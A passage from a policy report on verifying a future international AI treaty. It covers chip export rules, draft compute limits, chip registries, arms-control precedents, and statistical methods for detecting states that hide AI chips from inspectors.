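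The legal objection is more serious. BIS has authority over exports, and WilmerHale questions whether that extends to a service that a foreign company provides with chips it already owns. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. The House passed that bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS replies that the new control is a "logical extension of existing controls" because it restricts how American hardware is used, not cloud computing in general. If a court disagreed, BIS would probably keep its power over shipments to the five countries but could lose its main source of information about tenants.

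Host governments object to the unequal treatment of the five countries' own companies, which now need a licence to buy chips that an American competitor can import with a monthly report. The exemption is based on the assumption that American ownership lowers the risk. This is partly justified, because BIS can demand records from a US parent and prosecute its executives at home. But much of the compute that ByteDance rents in Johor comes through an American company, and an employee with access to the servers could divert them whatever the parent's nationality. An exemption based on regular inventories and customer checks would match the risk more closely, and a Malaysian company could also qualify.

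## What a treaty would require states to declare

Export-control filings go to one government and cover goods subject to its laws. An AI treaty would need figures that rival governments could all check, including figures on chips that Chinese companies design and make. No such treaty exists, so researchers' proposals are the only guide to what states would declare.

The distinction that Baker and colleagues draw between declared and undeclared uses of compute gives a state four things to show, and each calls for a different declaration:

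| What a state must show | What it would have to declare |
|---|---|
| A model came from the training run that the state describes | The run's code, data and compute |
| The model passes the tests that the rules require | The model, or a secure way of testing it |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | The chips at each site and how they spent their time |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips | Every chip or site above an agreed size |

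A treaty that only required safety tests would rely most on the first two rows. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would rely more on the last two, because a state could break the cap with a run it never declared.

### A draft with a limit of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, so the draft is strict. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require advance approval for runs above 10^22. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train.

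The draft's limit on hardware follows from its limits on training. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform:

16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with 16 chips could therefore do a small training run unnoticed, but a prohibited run would be too slow to be practical. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a facility that the state had declared to a new international inspectorate. Chips would count as one group if they share a building, have fast links between them or work on the same job.

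The limit is equivalent to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit, but a single server with eight B200s, at about 20 H100e, would exceed it. In the units of US export law, the limit is 253,184 TPP, about 2% of the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The draft also limits a group's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. This matters for chips like the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of memory. It would take 107 H20s to exceed the limit on speed and only 14 to exceed the limit on memory.

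Each state would have these main duties:

- **Within 120 days** of the agreement taking effect, find every group of chips above the limit, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips.
- **Every 90 days**, update the register.
- **At least 14 days before moving any AI chips**, at home or abroad, notify the inspectorate and wait for its approval.
- **Before any training run above 10^22 operations**, estimate the run's compute and give inspectors supervised access to its code and data.
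- **When a chip breaks**, keep counting it as a working chip until the inspectorate certifies its destruction.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, even by the timetable in the draft's own appendix. Authorities are expected to register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. A state that kept to this timetable would miss the treaty's deadline by about 20 months. Inspectors would then have to accept late declarations as normal, which would make it easier for a state to explain away a hidden cluster that had just turned up. Scher and colleagues consider writing later deadlines for smaller clusters into the treaty, but worry that this would give states more time to hide chips.

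The 14-day rule would create a lot of paperwork. In 2025 sellers added more than 800,000 H100e a month to the world's stock. If all of that came in GB200 racks of about 180 H100e each, the inspectorate would have to approve roughly 4,400 racks a month. The draft presumes approval for sales between members, so software could handle most of them. But the draft sets no minimum quantity, so an operator returning one faulty chip to its maker would apparently have to give two weeks' notice.

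### How far the proposals differ

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numerical limits. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table converts their hardware limits to H100s at 16-bit precision:

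| Proposal | Bans training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Monitors or licenses hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 1,000 H100s |

A run of 5 × 10^25 operations would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. The hardware limits matter more for declarations, because they determine how many sites a state has to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts (enough power for about 10,000 H100s) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (enough for about 100). Many of these sites hold no AI chips, but someone would have to verify that.

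Miotti and colleagues also propose an absolute ceiling on hardware of about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre proposes one of about 100,000. The Abilene campus, planned for about a million H100e, would exceed both. Its owners would have a strong reason to argue that it was several smaller clusters, so the definition of a cluster would probably be among the most contested parts of the treaty.

The other four proposals focus on methods and do not specify the limits. Two of them are Wasil and colleagues' *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) and Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both include a registry of chip locations and inspections of chip factories. Wasil and colleagues add financial intelligence, while Harack and colleagues add the tracking of chip production and official approval before training.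 Neither includes regular reports on how much compute each operator uses, which Scher and colleagues would require. A state could therefore meet all the reporting duties in either proposal without telling inspectors how heavily its chips had been used.

### Chips, sites, owners or training runs

A treaty could ask states to declare any of four things, or a combination:

| Declared unit | What it would help to catch | What it could miss |
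|---|---|---|
| Chips | A batch that disappears between the factory and the data centre | Who rents the chips and what they run |
| Sites | A large new building that nobody has declared | Faster chips in an old building; many small sites working together |
| Owners | A company that holds more than its allowance | Renters, and chips whose owner stays silent |
| Training runs | A declared run that breaks the limit | Any run that the developer leaves out |

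*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends monitoring both chips and data centres but relying mainly on chips. One reason is that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could together carry out a run that needs 100,000 chips, although no single site would look large enough. Another is that only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas anyone with land and electricity can build a data centre, and a secret one may be hard to find. Chips are also closer to what the treaty is meant to control, since a data centre can't train anything without them.

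Verification would start with a record of each chip's location, made either when the chip leaves the factory or through a declaration that inspectors confirm. Cameras or on-chip security features would then show whether the chip had moved.

This approach works much better for new chips than for old ones. Companies had already bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and about 4.5 million of those are not attributed to any named company in public estimates. Scher and colleagues reject ignoring the old chips until new ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. A state that gathered 1 per cent of the 20 million, or 200,000 H100e, in one place could reach the draft's prohibited level of training in about 84 minutes, under the same speed assumptions as before.

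Chips are also easy to move, and an inspector has to enter a building to count them, whereas a satellite can check a declared site without anyone's permission. The argument that a narrow supply chain makes chip production easy to check is weaker for China. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, so other states couldn't check a Chinese production figure without access to factories or their records.

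A treaty would probably work best if it required states to declare each chip and the site where it is kept. Inspectors would then know which sites to visit and which chips they should find there. Declaring each chip's owner would establish who was responsible if it went missing. States would need to declare training runs only if the treaty limited training, and those declarations would be useful only if inspectors already knew how many chips the developer could have used.

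### What a chip registry would record

The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would list each chip's location, type, serial number where available, and links to other chips. It has no field for the owner or for the customer who rents the chip. A registry that could answer the questions raised by sites like Nusajaya, where the operator, the chips' owner and their user may all be different companies, would need at least the following:

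| Field | Who knows it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and model | Chip maker | Never |
| Owner | Seller and buyer | At each sale |
| Location | Site operator | At each move |
| Links to other chips | Site operator | When engineers rebuild the network |
| Main customers | Cloud company | When a large contract starts or ends |
| Status (stored, running, broken or destroyed) | Site operator | At installation, failure or disposal |

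The chip maker would create an entry for each chip before it left the factory. At every sale, the seller and buyer would separately confirm the serial numbers. If a seller reported shipping 1,000 chips and the buyer confirmed 950, officials would learn about the missing 50 without an inspection. A national authority would collect the entries from companies and pass them to the treaty's inspectorate.

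The registry would be large but manageable. It would have about 10.7 million entries before counting Google's TPUs: the 7 million Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell chips sold outside China by October 2025, 1.5 million H20s, 1.4 million Amazon Trainium2s and about 800,000 Huawei Ascends. Banks routinely track more accounts than that. Keeping the entries current would be harder, because companies often move machines and change customers for ordinary business reasons.

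Most of the first entries for new chips would have to come from Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan probably couldn't sign the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

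### Keeping declarations secret

A rival could use a complete registry to target a state's chips. Scher and colleagues count this partly as a benefit, because other states could more easily disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement. But a government deciding whether to sign might see it as the best reason to refuse. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the 1991 START I treaty, and exchanged the coordinates and site plans of their strategic weapons under a separate, classified agreement.

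A state could also commit to a registry without showing all of it. For each chip, the state would feed the entry and a secret random number into a standard mathematical function, which produces a short code. It would give the other parties only the codes. Inspectors would choose some codes at random, the state would reveal the matching entries and random numbers, and the inspectors would run the function on them to check that the codes match. The state couldn't alter an entry after the exchange without changing its code, and the random number would stop a rival from working out an entry by trying likely serial numbers.

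This method protects most of the details, but the number of codes reveals the number of chips unless the state mixes in dummy entries. A code also proves only that the state hasn't changed its original entry, not that the entry was true.

Chips that report their own location could reveal less than a registry does. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip might disclose only its general location, such as the country. That would show that the chip hadn't crossed a border, but it wouldn't be enough for an inspector to find it.

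China would have a further reason for secrecy. If it declared its smuggled chips by serial number, American authorities could trace each one to its first buyer and prosecute the people who diverted it. If China left them out, its first declaration would omit about a quarter of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is in the country. Negotiators could forbid governments to use treaty declarations in export-control cases, but the US Congress might object to an effective amnesty for smugglers.

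### What states could supply on the first day

Companies and governments already hold much of the information for a first declaration, but it is scattered among them:

| Field | Best existing record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model and quantity | Chip makers' sales records; China's stocktake of March 2025 | Chips that owners have since resold, smuggled or scrapped |
| Serial number | Makers' production and warranty records | Where the chip is now |
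| Location | Shipping records; new monthly reports to BIS; Epoch AI's list of sites | Small sites, and moves after delivery |
| Owner | Sales contracts and company accounts | Buyers who went through resellers |
| Customer | Cloud contracts; checks under the US remote-access rule | The customers of a customer |
| Links between chips | Operators' engineering plans | Almost any public information |
| Training runs | Developers' logs; notifications to the EU above 10^25 operations | Official records of most smaller runs |

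China's government may be better prepared than America's, because its stocktake asked operators for chip numbers, while the United States has never completed a national count. But China's earlier registration order covered only centres with room for roughly 170 H100s or more, over ten times the draft treaty's limit of 16. The planned American energy survey would cover only centres with at least about 43 times the power that 16 H100s need.

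The two governments would also differ in how well they could check each other. American companies designed most of the foreign chips in China, so the United States could compare part of China's declaration with those companies' sales records. The records would cover legal imports but would help little with Chinese-designed chips, which make up about half of ChinaTalk's total. China would have no sales records for the much larger American stock and would have to rely on what Nvidia, Google and the others disclosed. It would probably ask for access to those companies' books before accepting any American figure.

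### First declarations in arms control

Earlier treaties also began with inventories. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that each navy had to scrap, but battleships are hard to hide. Nuclear and chemical weapons are closer comparisons because they are easier to conceal, and first declarations of them have gone wrong in several ways.

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. In 1997, the IAEA introduced a broader agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states also declare every building on a nuclear site and the manufacture of important equipment.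 An equivalent AI treaty would require states to declare every hall at a data centre, including any said to hold no AI chips, along with the factories that make chips, memory and servers.

In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Chemical analysis of inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over a number of years. North Korea then refused access to two sites that might have shown how much it had made, and in 1993 it threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chips provide no comparable evidence. An H100 used for a year on a banned training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and a server hall shows no trace of chips removed a month earlier. Inspectors would therefore depend far more on logs and purchase records, which the state being inspected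 might control.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It declared its nuclear material that year but didn't reveal the weapons until 1993. Inspectors used the operating records of its enrichment plant to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, and found this consistent with the amount declared. They could do this because the records had survived and the government cooperated. TSMC's production records could be used in the same way to check declarations of chips. A treaty should therefore require manufacturers to preserve such records from the day negotiations begin, since companies could otherwise legally delete them.

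The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives states 30 days to make their first declarations, compared with 120 days in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The United States declared its weapons promptly but didn't submit declarations for its chemical industry until 2000, because it first needed a law and regulations requiring companies to report. AI chips are overwhelmingly privately owned, so the same delay could affect nearly all of an American declaration. States can also make honest mistakes. Albania reported about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in 2003, after finding it in old bunkers. Inspectors therefore need a way to accept corrections without treating each one as proof of cheating.

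Chips differ most from chemical weapons and nuclear material in how fast the stock grows. Chemical stockpiles were mostly old and shrinking when states declared them. At the 2025 rate of sales, companies would add more than 3 million H100e during the 120 days that the draft allows for an inventory. That is about 16 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so a declaration would need an exact date and a separate list of chips in transit. A state can also use chips in another country over a network, which has no close nuclear equivalent. Chips are easier to declare in one respect, because each can carry a unique number and a secret key to prove its identity, whereas uranium arrives in bulk and inspectors have to weigh and sample it.

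### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about counting chips. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

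President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Neither report mentions an exchange of figures on chips, data centres or training runs.

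Export controls make such an exchange harder to propose. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips among the unresolved disputes and reports that the two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. As long as the United States is trying to limit China's compute, Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that it would use any figures they supplied to tighten the limits.

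Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support for now, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The experts VOA interviewed expected some arrangement for reporting incidents, but no talks on comprehensive rules for AI.

An incident channel could still help prepare for compute declarations. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty in which the two governments set up secure communications and start exchanging confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted by VOA, points out that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to share. Compute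 declarations would need the same two steps, and so far only China has taken the first.

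## Testing a declaration for errors and omissions

If the United States and China ever exchanged declarations of their AI chips, each would first check whether the other's figures added up. Nuclear inspectors do this with an inventory balance. The IAEA calculates it for one site, or part of a site, over the period between two physical counts:

unexplained difference = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

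The amount in brackets is the book inventory, the stock that should be there according to the records. The closing stock is what the operator counts and inspectors verify. For a country's chips, the increases would be production and imports, and the decreases would be exports and retired chips.

For countable items, the difference between recorded and physical stock should be zero, and any other result needs investigating, according to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*. But operators have to weigh and sample powders and liquids, and every measurement is slightly off. At a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent. The true value lies within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. For a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year, the standard error would be 80 kilograms,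 ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

Chips can be counted one by one, so a country's chip accounts should in principle balance exactly. But its first declaration would rest partly on estimates, and until inspectors had replaced those with serial numbers, the accounts would have a margin of error, much as accounts of plutonium powder do.

### A balance for 2 million H100e

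In a hypothetical country, records imply a stock of 2 million H100e at the end of the year, but inspectors find 1.9 million because the government has moved 100,000 to a secret site.

| Term | H100e | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,200,000 | 120,000 (10 per cent) |
| Plus domestic production | 400,000 | 60,000 (15 per cent) |
| Plus imports | 600,000 | 60,000 (10 per cent) |
| Minus exports | 100,000 | 20,000 (20 per cent) |
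| Minus retired chips | 100,000 | 30,000 (30 per cent) |
| Book inventory | 2,000,000 | 151,000 |
| Minus inspectors' count | 1,900,000 | 38,000 (2 per cent) |
| Unexplained difference | 100,000 | 156,000 |

The errors are invented but fairly generous to the inspectors, given that published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. If they are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In thousands:

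√(120² + 60² + 60² + 20² + 30² + 38²) ≈ 156

The missing cluster is smaller than the standard error, so it wouldn't stand out. To avoid accusing honest states, the IAEA generally sets its tests so that an honest operator has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors using that standard would ignore any difference below 2.33 standard errors, or 363,000 H100e. A real loss of 100,000 H100e would exceed that threshold only about 5 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 563,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the country's stock.

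By the same calculation, inspectors could detect a loss of 100,000 H100e nine times out of ten only if the standard error of the whole balance were below 28,000 H100e, or 1.4 per cent of the book inventory.

Errors that share a cause make the balance less certain. If the analysts overstated the speed of the country's most common chip, their estimates of opening stock, production and imports would all be too high. Those three errors would add up to 240,000 instead of partly cancelling, and the standard error of the balance would rise to about 246,000. The IAEA calls errors like this systematic, and distinguishes them from random errors, which inspectors can reduce by repeating a measurement.

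China would be a harder case than the imaginary country. ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for smuggled chips runs from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e. Treating this range as a bell curve, which is only roughly right because it is so lopsided, gives a standard error of about 350,000 H100e from smuggled chips alone.

A state that wanted to hide chips could also do more than hope that the errors covered them. The IAEA's list of concealment methods translates easily:

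- **Invent a departure.** An operator could record 100,000 H100e as scrapped, and the balance would close at zero. This is why the treaty text by Scher and colleagues keeps counting a broken chip until inspectors certify its destruction.
- **Claim that the chips are still there.** The records would again balance, and inspectors could find the gap only by checking the machines themselves.
- **Borrow replacements.** Chips from another site could fill the empty racks during a visit. Reading serial numbers, or visiting both sites on the same day, would expose this.

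Hiding chips that never entered the records requires none of these tricks. If smugglers brought in 100,000 H100e of chips and nobody recorded them, the chips would be missing from both the book inventory and the inspectors' count, so the difference between the two would be zero.

A difference that stands out still needs an explanation. The 50,000-GPU gap at Megaspeed has several possible innocent causes, and a balance can't distinguish between them.

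### New chips recorded one by one

Suppose the million H100e the country added during the year were all B200s. That would be 400,000 chips, each with a serial number the factory had recorded. If 100,000 H100e were missing, inspectors would be looking for 40,000 identifiable chips. If clerical mistakes normally left one entry in a thousand unresolved, they would account for 400 chips, a hundredth of the number missing. Inspectors would also know who had last signed for each missing chip.

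Good records of new chips do surprisingly little for the national balance at first, because most of its uncertainty comes from the opening stock:

| What inspectors have | Standard error (H100e) | Chance of detecting a loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for every term except the final count | 156,000 | 5 per cent |
| Exact records of production, imports and exports | 129,000 | 6 per cent |
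| Those records, certified retirements, and a physical count at each end of the year | 45,000 | 46 per cent |
| Serial numbers for every chip, with 0.1 per cent unresolved | about 2,000 | nearly 100 per cent |

The check in the third row depends on an accurate first physical count, because in nuclear accounting the closing count for one period becomes the opening stock for the next. If a state hid 100,000 H100e before the first count, those chips would be missing from every later balance, even if the balances added up perfectly. The first count therefore matters more than any later one, and inspectors would have to make it with the worst records.

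An inspector could also miss chips that have been sold but are not yet running, since Epoch AI allows for a lag of several months between sale and deployment. If the 400,000 B200s arrived at a steady rate over the year and each took three months to install, about 100,000 of them, or 250,000 H100e, would be in crates or half-built racks at the end of the year. An inspector who counted only running servers would report a shortage two and a half times the size of the secret cluster.

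The IAEA checks transfers by matching each reported shipment with the receipt reported at the other end, and it sends states the results twice a year. That would be too slow for chips. Running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so someone could use a missing shipment of that size to finish a very large training run months before anyone noticed the unmatched entry. The IAEA plans how often to inspect nuclear material around similar time limits. It estimates, for example, that a state could turn plutonium metal into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days. A chip registry could compare reports automatically every night, but only if sellers and buyers reported each transfer promptly.

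### Random checks of the registry

No inspectorate could examine every chip in a large country, and it wouldn't need to. If a fraction *f* of the entries in a registry is false, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random checks is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For a registry of 2 million H100s, a 95 per cent chance of success requires:

| False entries | Share of registry | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
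| 100,000 | 5 per cent | 59 |
| 20,000 | 1 per cent | 299 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 17 | 0.00085 per cent | about 323,000 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of checks is 3 divided by *f*. The last row is one chip more than the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone hold outside a declared facility. The sample there is so large that it would no longer be right to treat the checks as independent draws, so the table uses the IAEA's own formula, which allows for the shrinking pool:

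*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

*N* is the number of entries, *D* is the number of false entries that inspectors want to catch, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all.

 The sampling method is therefore excellent at catching large-scale falsification and useless for enforcing a limit of 16 chips.

Inspectors can also accept a detection probability below 95 per cent. The IAEA commonly works with 20, 50 or 90 per cent. If 1 per cent of entries are false, checking 69 gives an even chance of finding at least one. Four such inspections a year raise the chance to 94 per cent, as long as the false entries stay in the registry.

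The formula depends on several assumptions, and each could fail for chips.

The figure of 299 checks assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If they spotted a decoy only 80 per cent of the time, they would need 373 checks. If they read only the label on the casing, they would miss good decoys however many checks they made. The scheme alleged in the Supermicro case relied on this weakness.

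**Inspectors choose chips at random from the whole registry.** Suppose 200 sites hold 10,000 chips each. A random sample of 299 chips would take inspectors to about 155 sites. They could travel less by picking 10 sites and checking 30 chips at each, but if the 20,000 false entries were all at two sites, they would have only about a 10 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. If inspectors could verify chips' identities over a network, a random sample of the whole registry would be much cheaper.

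Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, noted that the IAEA's formula treats every item in a group as having the same weight, which is rarely exactly true. In a registry of 1 million H100s and 400,000 B200s, hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s takes 100,000 false entries if the missing chips are H100s, but only 40,000 if they are B200s, so the number of checks needed rises from 41 to 104. Inspectors can avoid this by sampling each model separately. The missing chips would then make up 10 per cent of whichever group they belonged to, and 29 checks in each group would be enough.

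A false entry is evidence of cheating but not proof, because large registries also contain honest mistakes. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the IAEA's measure as the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to matter. If half a per cent of entries had a mistyped serial number or an outdated location, 299 checks would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors would need to find the chip behind each bad entry before drawing a conclusion, and then perhaps take a further sample.

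Even if all these assumptions held, random checks would test only correctness, because a chip at an unlisted site has no chance of selection.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips becomes impractical first as the permitted amount of compute falls, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings:

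| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very, on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small condensers on a 12-metre container | Similar to ordinary air conditioning |

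American building statistics support the pattern. Cooling towers serve 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Packaged air-conditioning units, the kind a 100-chip site might use, serve 43 per cent of all commercial buildings.

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on much weaker evidence, from a single image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

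The limit in megawatts also corresponds to more compute as chips improve. At a PUE of 1.2, a 10 MW site could run about 5,700 H100s. With GB200s, the same site could provide as much compute as about 10,000 H100s, and with the mix of chips that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, as much as about 19,000.

Other detection methods also work less well on small data centres. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and smelters, and a site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records. Most of the traffic in a training run stays on the site's internal network, where monitoring from outside would miss it. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so inspectors can use them to help confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a whole country.

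Splitting a cluster into small sites doesn't necessarily hide it from inspectors. If 100,000 H100e were spread over 100 sites and each had an independent 3 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the search method can't recognise sites of that size, the chance is zero regardless of how many there are.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out.

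### How firm is the million-chip ceiling?

Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about a million H100e. The estimate assumes that researchers could name the owners of most of the 4.5 million H100e with no owner listed in Epoch AI's data, but it doesn't depend on finding any buildings.

The figure of one million is a judgement about research that nobody has done. Leaving only one million untraced would require tracing 78 per cent of the 4.5 million, and tracing half would leave 2.25 million.

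Errors in total sales matter less than errors in the shares assigned to each company or the omission of some makers' chips. Epoch AI estimates the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips as shares of total Nvidia sales, so if the total were 5 per cent too low, correcting it would raise both the named and unnamed holdings by about 5 per cent. The makers that Epoch AI leaves out could account for up to 2 million H100e, twice the supposed ceiling.

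A bigger weakness is that the ceiling concerns who owns chips, but an inspector looking for a hidden cluster needs to know where they are. Epoch AI's ownership data don't show where a company keeps its chips, and its site data covered only about 46 per cent of working AI compute in December 2026. A private group hiding from its own government might have to get its chips from the unassigned ones, but a government breaking a treaty could use chips belonging to its best-known companies.

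Physical limits probably give a better upper bound on how much compute a single site could hide. The Abilene campus, planned for about a million H100e, needs roughly 1.2 gigawatts, which would be extremely hard to conceal. A million hidden chips would almost certainly have to be spread across sites, which would make them harder to use for one training run.

### Underwater and underground

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, far more than real underwater data centres use. A partly submerged one near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

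Power and cooling turned out to be manageable, but maintenance was a severe obstacle. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half-hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which they can't easily do inside a sealed capsule under the sea.

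A working underwater site would be difficult to detect. Inspectors would have the best chance of finding one during construction or maintenance, because few shipyards can build the pressure vessels and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underwater site less likely than an underground one or a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building, where staff and deliveries attract little attention. They studied only the underwater option in detail, so the ranking is a judgement. It still suggests that an inspectorate with limited money should spend most of it searching on land.

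### Combining sources of evidence

A hidden site might escape any one method but not all of them. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. Suppose that, for a particular hidden site, the chances of success are 50 per cent for imagery, 40 for power records, 30 for sales records, 40 for intelligence work and 30 for whistleblowers:

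1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 91 per cent

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the detection methods being independent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual detection and power monitoring as independent. They are physically independent, but a determined cheat could defeat both at once by choosing a large factory with its own generators. The combined chance of detection would then fall to 71 per cent. If the operator also kept the staff small and loyal, cutting the chances to 15 per cent for intelligence and 5 per cent for whistleblowers, the combined chance would fall to 43 per cent.

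The chance that an employee reports the site depends heavily on the size of the workforce. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, 200 employees would give an 87 per cent chance of at least one report, and 20 employees only 18 per cent. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as three of their six "largely independent" methods, but they also say that the first two depend on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A small, carefully chosen staff would weaken both methods at the same time, and would probably make it harder to recruit informants too.

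Published estimates can share errors, as Epoch AI's site and sales figures and the estimates of smuggling do. Before treating sources as independent, inspectors would have to trace each figure to its origin. A utility's meter readings and a factory's production log would usually be independent of each other.

Strong checks in one area don't make up for weak checks in another because, as Baker and colleagues note, a violator would choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If random checks caught false registry entries 95 per cent of the time but searches found hidden sites only 30 per cent of the time, the violator would build a hidden site. It could also combine smaller violations, such as keeping some chips at a hidden site and leaving some work at a declared site unreported, each small enough to pass as ordinary error.

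### False alarms

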